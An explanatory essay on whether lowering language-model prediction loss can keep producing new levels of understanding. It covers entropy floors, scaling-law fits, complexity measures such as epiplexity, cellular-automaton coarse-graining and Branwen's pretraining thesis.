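# Whether minimising prediction loss can yield new levels of understanding without limit

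## Prediction loss, its floor, and the question

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting it to improve its predictions. Prediction loss, also called cross-entropy, measures how poorly the model predicts on average, and it falls as the model assigns higher probability to the pieces that actually come next. Models with lower loss have tended to have better grammar, wider knowledge and skills such as translation and programming. This raises the question of whether a model would keep forming new kinds of concept if training lowered the loss further, and whether that process could continue without end.

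Prediction loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable even for a perfect predictor, so the loss can fall only by a finite amount. This does not imply that understanding or ability is similarly limited, and explaining why requires an exact account of what the loss measures.

### Learning by prediction

Models read text as tokens, which are usually common words or fragments of words. At each position in the training text, the model receives the preceding tokens and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may hold a hundred thousand entries. The right answer is the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

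The model's output depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has many billions of them. Training changes them by gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on a small batch of text. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns only in this way.

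The loss at a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text "she poured a cup of" is followed by "tea". A model that gave "tea" a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits, because −log₂(1/4) = 2. If further training raises the probability to 1/2, the loss drops to 1 bit. Each doubling of the probability lowers the loss by one bit, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. The loss grows without limit as p approaches 0, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one word has a large loss whenever another word appears. Prediction loss is the average of these values over a long text.

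Base-2 logarithms give loss in bits, but machine-learning papers more often use natural logarithms, which give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Most papers report loss per token, which causes more confusion because token length varies between models and kinds of text. For one small open model, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, counted an average of 4.79 characters per token on web pages and 3.93 on poetry. Longer tokens are usually harder to guess, so a higher loss per token doesn't necessarily mean worse prediction.

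The remedy is to convert losses to bits per character or per byte, which are nearly the same for plain English. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, give the rule for bits per byte, which is to divide the loss in nats per token by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), then by the average number of bytes per token. Their tokens averaged 3.92 bytes on general web text and 2.82 on mathematical web text, so a loss of 2.6 nats per token would be 0.96 bits per byte on the general text and 1.33 on the mathematical text.

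### Why the loss has a floor

In the cup example, assume that half of all writers who reach that point in such a sentence continue with "tea", a quarter with "coffee" and a quarter with "milk". No model can identify which writer produced the sentence, so it minimises its average loss by assigning exactly those probabilities. That loss is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. This is the entropy of the distribution, −Σ p log p, and it depends only on the writers.

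Now take a model that gives "tea" 1/4, "coffee" 1/4 and "milk" 1/2. Its average loss is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits. The extra quarter of a bit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the true probabilities p and the model's probabilities q. The split holds for any p and q:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

expected loss = entropy + KL divergence

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The expected loss therefore cannot go below the entropy. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates this entropy floor with the loss of the best possible predictor, which no increase in model size or data can change. The loss above the floor is the reducible loss.

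Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, consider calibrated models, for which tokens given a 70% probability turn up 70% of the time. For such a model, the reducible loss equals the information about the next token that the preceding text contains and the model fails to extract. A model could be calibrated and still extract none of this information, if it ignored the context and always returned the overall frequency of each word.

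The floor applies to the average loss on new text. A large enough model can get below the floor on its training text by memorising which word came next. Badger and Neligeorge argue that training below the entropy of the data makes predictions on new text worse. Unless stated otherwise, loss here means loss on text outside the training set.

The floor for English varies with the kind of text and with how much of it the predictor receives. Extra context can lower the entropy of the next token but, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes, never raises it. For example, a character's surname is hard to guess on the first page of a novel but easy by the fiftieth, when the predictor has already seen it.

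### How unpredictable English is

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the floor with a guessing game. A person read part of an unfamiliar passage and guessed the next letter until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was correct 79 times.

The string of guess counts contains the same information as the original text, because an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from the counts alone. Shannon could therefore bound the entropy of English using how often the guesser needed one guess, two guesses and so on. When the guesser knew about 100 preceding letters, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, compared with 4.75 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely.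 Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error, and expected that structure running over paragraphs and chapters might lower the figure further.

Language models can play the same game over much longer stretches of text. Scheibner and colleagues ran four of them on web pages, news, poetry and other texts. With 100 characters of context, the losses on web pages fell within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, although the losses on poetry did seem to reach a plateau. On one interpretation of the curve, less than half a bit per character remains. The curve is also compatible with W. Hilberg's 1990 conjecture that the entropy per character shrinks towards zero as the context grows. A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, so these measurements cannot establish how much lower the floor is.

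Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made the most recent estimate of the floor, using web pages collected in August 2026 because these were less likely to be in the models' training data. Their working value is 0.317 nats per byte, or about 0.46 bits, with a plausible range from 0.38 to 0.48 bits. A small error in the floor causes a large error in the reducible part of the loss. For a model with a loss of 0.6 bits per byte on those pages, the reducible part could be anything from 0.12 to 0.22 bits. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the uncertainty in the floor their most important limitation.

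### Scaling laws and the constant E

Many estimates of the floor come from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the losses of models of different sizes. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + (N/N₀)^−a + (D/D₀)^−b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and N₀, D₀, a and b are fitted constants. The term with N is the extra loss from using a model too small to represent the best predictor, and it shrinks as the model grows. The term with D is the extra loss from limited training, and it shrinks as the amount of data grows. E is the loss that would remain if both N and D were infinite.

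In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted this form to more than 400 training runs and obtained E = 1.69 nats per token. They wrote that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text. English usually has four to five characters per token, so this is roughly 0.5 to 0.6 bits per character, close to the bottom of Shannon's range.

The agreement is encouraging, but E is a fitted parameter, and it equals the entropy only if an infinitely large model of the type in use, given unlimited data, could match the true distribution exactly. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) state this assumption in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. If models of that type can't learn some regularity in text at any size, E will include the resulting loss as if it came from randomness, and will be higher than the entropy.

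Even if we grant the assumption, the data do not determine E precisely. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph, corrected a fault in the fitting procedure and got E = 1.82 instead of 1.69. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The original formula implies that its loss was 0.23 nats per token above the floor, and the corrected one implies 0.16, so a better fit to much the same data removes almost a third of the apparent room for improvement.

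The choice of formula can matter even more. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on computer code and fitted two different laws to the results. The form above gave a floor of 0.219. A more flexible form, with a slightly smaller average error (0.82% against 1.03%), gave a floor of practically zero. Luo and colleagues defend the near-zero floor by pointing out that a stretch of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in a finite collection, so the next token is always determined within that collection. This is true of the training set, where a model could reach zero loss by memorising the code. But they measured their losses on separate code, written by engineers who could have continued it in more than one way, and the argument gives no reason to expect a floor of zero there.

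Both formulas describe the runs they were fitted to, but their predictions differ at scales where no one has trained a model. The standard form is weakest at extrapolation. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), its errors grow as the gap in computing power widens between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicts. Because a fitted E is an extrapolation to infinity, it is reasonable evidence that the curve is bending but poor evidence of exactly where it levels off.

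### What "unbounded progress" could mean

The loss on text cannot be negative, so a model with a loss of 0.6 bits per byte can improve by at most 0.6 bits per byte, whatever the true floor is. If progress means a fall in the loss, the remaining progress is therefore finite. The loss could keep falling forever, as the scaling formula implies if N and D can grow forever, but the steps would get smaller and add up to no more than 0.6 bits per byte.

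So a claim of unbounded progress has to be about something other than the loss. It may concern learned structure, meaning the regularities and concepts the model uses to predict, or ability, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks the system can carry out. Structure and ability can change independently of the loss and of each other. Suppose a model learns a rule that saves ten bits on one character in a billion. The average loss falls by only a hundred-millionth of a bit per character, too little to notice on a graph, yet the rule might be central to a branch of mathematics that few people write about. A finite gap above the floor has room for an endless series of such rules, provided that the reductions in loss shrink fast enough for their total to stay within the gap. This happens, for example, if the first rule closes half of the gap and each later one closes half of what is left.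 Conversely, a model may lower its loss by storing many names and addresses, yet gain little structure or ability beyond recall.

Henighan and colleagues found an early sign of this separation in models that predict images pixel by pixel. As the models grew, their prediction loss flattened out near its apparent floor. When the researchers trained the same models further to recognise objects in photographs, performance kept improving steadily with model size, past the point where prediction loss had begun to level off. They suggested that the last few bits of an image may carry much of its meaning. The result supports the idea that a small fall in loss can matter a great deal, but it covers a limited range of sizes and one kind of task, so it does not show that such gains continue without limit.

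In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a response to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, Gwern Branwen asked what would be left to emerge if the loss could fall by half again. The hopeful answer is that a new level of understanding would bring new concepts, which would reveal order in what had looked like noise and so could keep progress going. The sceptical answer is that practical limits on data, computing power and the search for good parameters keep models well short of the optimum for any objective, including prediction.

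## What would count as a higher level of understanding

The hopeful answer assumes that one level of understanding can be higher than another, and the usual illustration is planetary astronomy. A table of Mars's positions in the sky on past nights doesn't give its position tomorrow night. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move around the Sun in ellipses, and that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. With these laws, six numbers specify a planet's path and its position on it, so they can replace a table of any length. In 1687, Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a single law, under which any two bodies attract each other with a force that grows with their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them.

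Both steps shorten the description, and both add concepts. No row of the table contains an orbit, or even a position in space. In teaching slides on model discovery, the statistician Cosma Shalizi counts 14 numbers for the lights an observer sees in the sky and 54 for the planets in space, so the better description has more variables than the observations. Newton added force and mass, and his law covers much more than Kepler's, including tides and falling stones. It also accounts for the small departures from ellipses caused by planets pulling on one another. But using Newton's law can take more computation. Kepler's ellipse gives a planet's position on a chosen date after a short calculation, whereas following several bodies that attract one another takes a great many small steps.

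So a description can become shorter while the computation needed to use it grows, and making it shorter does not necessarily widen its range of uses. The formal definitions of structure differ mainly in whether they measure a description's length, the computation needed to use it, or its range of uses.

### The length of a description

The simplest candidate counts only length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts:

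K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. A string of a million repetitions of "01" has very low complexity because a short loop can print it. For a string without any pattern, the shortest program contains the string itself. Most strings are like this because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

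Kolmogorov complexity (K) captures the saving from replacing a table with an ellipse, but it is highest for pure noise. A page of coin flips scores higher than a page of Newton's *Principia* with the same number of symbols. No program can compute K in general, so researchers can only find upper limits for it. K also doesn't depend on running time, so a program that would take longer than the age of the universe counts the same as one of the same length that finishes in a second.

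Sophistication, which the computer scientist Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, leaves out the noise by counting only the bits needed to describe a set S of which x is a typical member. "Typical" means that picking x out of S takes about log₂|S| bits, as many as a random member would need. For a thousand coin flips, S can be the set of all thousand-bit strings, which has a very short description. For the million repetitions, S can contain only that one string, and its description is also short. Noise and simple repetition therefore both score low, as they should on a measure of structure.

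*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why sophistication is of little use on real data. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system of mathematics has a constant L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. This constant is often no more than a few thousand bits. A similar limit holds for sophistication, so nobody can prove that a particular string's sophistication comes near the terabytes of information in a large AI model. Sophistication also ignores running time. Given enough computing, a short program containing the laws of fluid motion and a suitable random starting state could reproduce the intricate swirls that form when two fluids mix. By this measure, much of the structure that scientists study amounts to a few simple laws.

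### Models that outgrow their class

In *The Calculi of Emergence*, Crutchfield (1994) asked how an observer with limited memory and time could discover anything new if it has to describe everything in the language it already has. In his framework, the observer receives a stream of measurements and looks for the smallest model that predicts it. Each state of the model is the set of all histories that give the same probabilities for everything that can follow. He calls this model an epsilon-machine.

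One of his examples is a source that emits 0s and 1s but never two 0s in a row. The probability of a 0 depends on how many 1s have appeared since the last 0. It is 1/4 after one, 1/3 after two and 3/8 after three, and it approaches 1/2 as the count grows. A model built only from states and transitions needs a separate state for every count, so it grows without limit as the observer demands more accuracy. Adding a counter that goes up by one at each 1 and resets at each 0 solves this. If the count is k, the probability of a 0 is k/(2(k + 1)), and this formula replaces the infinite list of states.

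Crutchfield's general procedure works in the same way. The observer starts from the raw data, arranges recurring sequences into a tree, and then builds a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The observer stops if the model settles at a finite size as its accuracy improves. If the model keeps growing and approaches the limit of the observer's memory, the observer looks for regularities among the states and uses groups of them as the states of a richer class of machine. Crutchfield calls this step innovation. An observer who doesn't take it will keep treating some orderly feature of the source as random.

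He applied the procedure to the logistic map, a simple equation whose output changes from regular to chaotic as one setting varies. At the first onset of chaos, one approximation had 47 states, and better approximations had more. When he replaced each unbranched chain of states with the string it produces, he found that two registers, A and B, could generate the strings by a repeated substitution in which A becomes BB and B becomes BA. Starting from A = 0 and B = 1, register B holds 1, then 10, then 1011, then 10111010. A small machine with two registers could now replace an automaton that needed infinitely many states.

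This is closer to the step from table to law than any measure of length is, because the new model contains an element that the old class could not express at any finite size. Like the rare mathematical rule imagined earlier, the counter barely lowers the prediction loss. With the probabilities above, the observer is 20 or more 1s into a run at only about one position in 95,000, so a model with about 20 states predicts almost as well as the counter. But the counter remains correct for runs of any length, including lengths that never occur in the data.

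Crutchfield acknowledges that his procedure is incomplete. Grouping the states is largely mechanical, but no one has a full list of the elements a learner might have to add, such as counters, stacks and registers, so the procedure leaves part of the search for each innovation unspecified. The classes are also only partially ordered, meaning that in some pairs neither class is higher, so he rejects using a single number for how high a model stands. Richer classes are also hard to learn. When *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* appeared, good learning techniques existed only for the two lowest classes in the standard hierarchy of formal languages.

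Growth in the number of states can be a misleading signal to move up. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), Crutchfield's later history of the field, warns that one family of methods often produces ever more states as the data increase, so the growth may come from the fitting method and not from the source. Richer classes can also take a learner only so far. Crutchfield calls the sequence open-ended, but the usual hierarchy of machines ends with the universal Turing machine, which can run any program. For a learner that can already represent any program, a new level has to mean a new concept within the same language.

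### Descriptions that follow their own rules

Cellular automata allow an exact test of such concepts. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that all update at once. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next colour for each of the eight possible neighbourhoods, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255. Some rules settle into a fixed or repeating pattern, others produce what looks like noise, and a few produce small structures that travel and collide.

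In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for coarser descriptions of these systems. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and chose a function P that turns each block into a single coarse cell. The coarse description passes their test if

P(N steps of the old rule) = one step of the new rule on P(start)

for every possible starting row. An observer who needs only the coarse picture can then discard the fine one at the outset and work entirely with the new rule.

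Rule 184, for example, can be read as a model of traffic in which a black cell is a car and a white cell is empty road. A car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty, and otherwise waits. In a longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld merged the cells in pairs and gave each pair one of three colours, for no cars, one car or two. The merged cells follow a rule of their own. When they are plotted, black regions are traffic jams and most grey regions are free-flowing traffic, although neither is part of the original rule.

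Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, which looks random, has a coarse description under rule 128, in which black regions shrink at a steady rate. Each coarse cell represents a block of three cells and is black only if all three are black. Changing a detail inside a block can alter the fine pattern without limit in space and time, but the coarse pattern stays the same as long as the block keeps its coarse colour. A higher level can therefore be predictable even though small changes at the level below have unlimited effects. They found no coarse description for the other 16 rules, which include rule 30, but in the later paper they suspected that more computing power would resolve these cases.

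But a description can pass this test and still be nearly useless. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, yet it has a coarse description under rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. The sequence 01010 can occur only in the starting row of rule 110, so if P marks that sequence black and everything else white, the coarse picture is blank from the first step on. Israeli and Goldenfeld also report a coarse description of rule 54 under rule 0. Yet when Crutchfield filtered out the regular background of rule 54, he found several kinds of particle that move and interact. These particles drift across the borders between blocks, which may be why descriptions based on fixed blocks leave them out. Israeli and Goldenfeld suggested that some systems may need more complex groupings than neighbouring cells.

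Their results also bear on whether levels are real or a matter of taste, because many automata have several valid coarse descriptions. The system determines which descriptions are valid, and the observer chooses among them. *Software in the natural world* (2024) combines this approach with Crutchfield's by building an epsilon-machine for the coarse variable alone. An epsilon-machine is the smallest machine that predicts as well as possible, in this case at the coarse variable's resolution.

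### Structure within a computing budget

Finzi and colleagues return to the length of programs, but they admit only programs that run within a time limit T. Each program P must assign probabilities to possible data, as a language model does. For data X, the best program P* is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. Their sum is the length of a two-part code, which describes the regularities and then everything they leave open. Epiplexity is the length of P*, and time-bounded entropy is the second term evaluated at P*. Since X stands for a whole data set, time-bounded entropy is the prediction loss per item multiplied by the number of items.

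Suppose that a data set contains a million bits, and that only three programs are available:

| Program | Length (bits) | Bits left to encode | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin flip | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | very short |
| Uses a large stock of patterns | 50,000 | 800,000 | 850,000 | moderate |
| Simulates the process behind the data | 2,000 | 800,000 | 802,000 | very long |

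With a moderate compute budget, the stock of patterns is the best predictor, and the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. If the budget is large enough to run the simulation, the epiplexity falls to 2,000 bits. The time-bounded entropy is 800,000 bits in both cases, so the prediction loss is the same even though the two predictors have little in common. Epiplexity therefore depends on the observer as well as the data.

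*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) points out that this measures the structure available in principle, and that training may never find the best program within a budget. To estimate the amount of structure, Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. They encode the training process rather than the network's parameters, because counting the bits in the parameters would overstate what the network has learned, especially when a large network is trained on little data.

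Their simpler method uses the loss curve. Imagine a sender and a receiver with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each new item using the current network's probabilities, and both networks then train on that item. By the end, the receiver has all the data and an identical trained network. Subtracting the bits that the finished network would need to encode the same data leaves an estimate of the information in the network:

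epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss on each item when it arrived − loss of the final network on that item)

This measure is the area between the loss curve and its final value. The area is small for noise, where the loss never falls, and for very simple data, where the loss falls at once and then stays flat. It is large when the loss falls steadily for a long time.

The estimate isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper limit from another. A stricter method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the KL divergence between them at each step. This gives an explicit code for the student, but it typically takes two to ten times as long. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, though both tend to rank similar data sets in the same order, so comparisons between data sets are more reliable than the absolute figures. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026),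 neither method naturally supplies a low-compute signal for each batch that gradient descent could follow. For now, epiplexity is mainly useful for measuring what a network has learned, and is hard to use directly as a training objective.

Measured by epiplexity, structure is a tiny share of the information in most data. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images at the same computing budget, and found the most structure in text. The images contained the most information overall, but more than 99% of it was unpredictable pixel detail.

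Finzi and colleagues also used chess to test whether epiplexity tracks anything useful. They trained some networks on the moves of a game followed by the final board, and others on the final board followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the board is harder, and the board-first networks ended with both a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After further training, the two groups did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the board-first networks were clearly better at judging which side had the stronger position. The networks had only 10 million parameters, and higher epiplexity helped on just one of the two tasks. Still, the result is direct evidence that a network with a higher loss can have learned more usable structure, at least when the prediction tasks differ.

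### When a shortage of computing creates concepts

Elementary cellular automata show the dependence on computing clearly, because every rule can be specified in the same eight bits of space. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict from a row of 64 cells what the row would be 48 steps later. They used 30 combinations of width and depth, and measured structure and randomness on 100 million tokens of output.

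Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, and the loss quickly reached its minimum, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. On rule 30 the networks made no progress, which gave the highest possible entropy and almost no epiplexity. On rule 54 the loss declined slowly as compute increased, and the networks learned a large amount of structure. Rule 30 appeared random because of the number of steps the networks had to predict. In another experiment with only eight steps of rule 30, a transformer reached the lowest possible loss.

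The structure in rule 54 may resemble that in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. This rule produces still blocks, oscillators, gliders that cross the grid, and guns that emit gliders. An observer with enough computing power can predict a distant future by applying the rule at every step, while one with less can identify the objects and learn their speeds and what happens when they collide. The second method needs a much longer program, since a larger grid holds more kinds of object and collision, but it reaches an answer sooner.

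Finzi and colleagues turn this into a definition of emergence. It compares two observers, one with much more computing power than the other. Both need about the same amount of structure to predict a single step, but the observer with less computing power needs more structure to predict many steps, and the gap grows without limit as the system gets larger. Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rule 54 and have not proved that the Game of Life meets the definition.

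In this test the networks had to predict the state after 64 steps. Some predicted it directly, while others, called looped models, also had to produce intermediate states, in 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages. As computing increased, the direct models improved gradually and their epiplexity rose. Below a certain amount of computing, the looped models did worse than the direct ones. Above it, the looped model with 16 stages, each covering four steps of the automaton, suddenly did better, and both the total length of its two-part code and its epiplexity fell abruptly. Looped models with fewer stages never had an advantage.

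Finzi and colleagues think the looped model had probably learned the simple rule and was applying it repeatedly, while the direct models had learned about particles and their collisions. They infer this from the sizes and losses and did not identify the concepts inside the networks. Including the intermediate states in the training data also helped the looped models. The experiment shows that a short solution that needs more computation can replace a longer one that needs less, but not that a network would find the useful division into steps by itself.

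If this interpretation is right, a limit on computing can make higher-level concepts necessary. A predictor with no such limit could apply the eight-bit rule 64 times and would not need the concept of particles. It also follows that a fall in epiplexity can mark an advance. Someone who had catalogued gliders for years and then discovered the rule of the Game of Life would have learned something important, even though the best program available to them had become shorter. They would still need the catalogue to make predictions that would take too much computation to simulate.

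Finzi and colleagues caution that such a collapse is uncommon. They expect more computing to reveal more structure in natural data, at least when the computing budget is not extraordinarily large. A short program might be able to simulate the world from basic physics, but they think it would need more computing than any physically possible observer is likely to have. For a language model, this makes growth in structure more likely than collapse, and the evidence for collapse comes from a single automaton.

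### Telling a new level from other kinds of progress

No single measure settles whether a trained model has reached a new level, but the work on automata suggests a criterion. The model should predict with variables that leave out detail and follow rules of their own. Those variables should also let it predict better than the old concepts could within the same limits on memory and computing. A model can lower its loss without meeting this criterion.

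Learning more facts, such as the names of ten more capital cities, may raise epiplexity, because a fact belongs in the best program whenever storing it takes fewer bits than it saves across the data. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content, so a rise could come from a new theory or from a longer list. Testing the learner on cases outside its training data distinguishes the two. Knowing ten capitals is no help in guessing the eleventh, whereas a learner with Crutchfield's counter can handle a longer run of 1s than any it was trained on. A theory can also cover more cases without getting longer, unlike a list.

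Greater reliability is harder to distinguish from a higher level of understanding, because both raise test scores. A model that goes from adding three-digit numbers correctly 70% of the time to 99% may be following the same procedure with fewer slips. The pattern of errors is more informative than the score, because slips tend to be scattered across the problems, while a missing concept causes errors past some boundary. For example, a learner with 20 states and no counter gives the same probability for every run beyond its last state. Adding states moves that boundary a little further out, while adding a counter removes it.

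Changing a description's notation doesn't change its content or scope. Short, fast programs translate binary numbers into decimal and back, so neither form has a much shorter description than the other. Israeli and Goldenfeld don't count merging cells in pairs and giving each of the four combinations its own colour as a coarse description, because it loses no information. Notation can still affect what a learner with limited computing manages to do. Long multiplication, for example, is far easier in decimal digits than in Roman numerals. But a learner could translate the Roman numerals into decimal, multiply and translate back with little extra computation, so the advance is the column-by-column procedure, which a learner could lack even after years of reading decimal numbers.

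## The argument that lower loss requires understanding

A model can lower its loss by storing more facts, by making fewer slips or by forming new concepts. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen sets out what he calls the pretraining thesis. It holds that the easy ways to improve eventually run out, so that a model trained only to predict text has to learn to reason. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

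1. Human writing carries traces of logic, cause and effect, lasting objects and other people's minds.
2. A model learns the cheap and frequent regularities first.
3. After that, it can remove what remains of the reducible loss only by modelling those traces.
4. Given enough data, parameters and computing power, training will find a model that does so.
5. Therefore the last bits of loss demand the most understanding.

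Few people dispute that writing carries traces of what it describes. A recipe reflects what heat does to eggs, and a quarrel in a novel reflects what each character knows. Predicting a text can also require reasoning that the writer didn't need. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a detective story. The author can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader has to reason from the clues to predict the name before the detective reveals it.

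### From letter frequencies to reasoning

Branwen shows how a model learns easy regularities first by following one that predicts text one character at a time. The losses he gives are only illustrative, and he bases them on watching small networks train.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so all 256 possible bytes are equally likely |
| about 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
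| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| just under 3 | Which words occur near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| about 2 | Enough word order and grammar for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and genres, so that a few sentences at a time sound human |
| about 0.7 | Branwen's figure for human readers |

A model learns letter frequencies quickly because every character is evidence about them. Words take longer, since a particular word may not appear in a dozen samples. Later, the useful clues are further back in the text, and each further tenth of a bit reduction in loss takes longer.

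Finzi and colleagues observed this order in a controlled test. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table giving the probability that one symbol would follow another. A network received the table with some rows missing and had to predict the sequence. It could read probabilities from the rows it had, but the best way to handle a missing row was to estimate it from the sequence so far. The network first learned to read the table, using overall symbol frequencies to fill the gaps, and only later learned to estimate the missing rows. Its final loss matched that of a predictor using both methods. The network had therefore learned a method that the program did not use, since the program never had to estimate anything.

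Branwen's best-known example concerns the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that has not learned how names relate to gender gives "he" and "she" equal probability, so its loss at that word is one bit. Learning that Janelle is a woman's name reduces that loss to almost zero. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character, in line with Branwen's figure of under 0.02. The average reduction is smaller in ordinary text, because most sentences contain no such choice. Other errors that readers find jarring, such as a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss.

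The arithmetic shows that when a model's text starts making much more sense, the loss can fall by only a tiny amount. The pretraining thesis also requires that, once the loss is low, a further tiny fall must come from the text making more sense.

### What the last bits contain

Branwen puts the gap between the models he describes and human readers at more than 0.4 bits per character, and attributes it to failures of understanding. A model might predict that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or lose track of what a dozen scheming dinner guests know about one another. He compares these failures with human decisions. Almost everyone can pick up a mug of tea, and people differ mainly in rare and unfamiliar choices, where one mistake among millions of decisions can send a person to prison. A small average improvement may therefore matter a great deal if it occurs in those choices.

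But the remaining loss also includes much that takes little understanding to predict, such as the street address of a shop or the middle name of a minor politician. A model can remove this part of the loss by storing facts. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, a blog post, gives chess as an example. A model that learns to predict the moves in all recorded games will learn to play well, but also how weak players go wrong and which openings were popular in the 1960s. The records fill several gigabytes, while the chess program Stockfish fits in 3 or 4 megabytes, so the post concludes that at least 99.9% of the information in the records is irrelevant to winning.

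That comparison exaggerates the problem, because many of those gigabytes record choices that no model could predict, and storing them doesn't help a model predict new games. Predicting which blunder a particular player will make can also take skill of its own. Still, saving a bit on a weak player's habits lowers the loss as much as saving a bit on the best move in a difficult position.

Branwen's own account of learning raises a similar difficulty. He suggests that a model can learn a separate routine for each very common problem, and that a very rare problem may offer too few examples for the model to do better than memorise the answer. General methods help between these extremes, where problems resemble one another without being the same. If so, the patterns that require the most understanding need not be the last ones a model learns. The last small reductions in loss might come largely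 from memorising rare facts, after the model has already learned the deeper regularities.

### Whether training finds the deeper model

Branwen explains why training would favour a general rule over memorisation by treating a large network as a collection of many smaller models. Those that memorise or rely on superficial cues improve fastest. A network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general procedure for addition would take up, so when the data contain few sums, memorising them is enough. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers alone. As the data include more of them, the stored table has to grow while the procedure stays the same size. Eventually the procedure takes up less space than the table for the same loss, and the network may switch to it abruptly.

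This reasoning requires that the rule have many varied uses in the data and that gradient descent be able to find it. Finzi and colleagues found a case where the second condition fails. A transformer reached the lowest possible loss when it ran eight steps of the cellular automaton rule 30, but not when it had to recover the starting row from the result. Training failed to use information that was in the data, although the lowest possible loss for the starting row and result together is the same in either order.

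In a related test, the researchers hid up to five cells of a 32-cell starting row and had the network predict the row four steps later. Here the loss did reach its lowest possible value, but the computing required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network were checking every way of filling them in. Five hidden cells can be filled in 32 ways, and thirty in about a billion. Lower loss can therefore require deeper inference that takes an impractical amount of computing.

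A low loss also does not guarantee that a model has found the simplest explanation of its data. Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor in this respect, considers every program that could have produced the data so far and weights each n-bit program by 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count more. No computer can carry it out exactly. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that prediction loss alone rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data, without favouring short programs.

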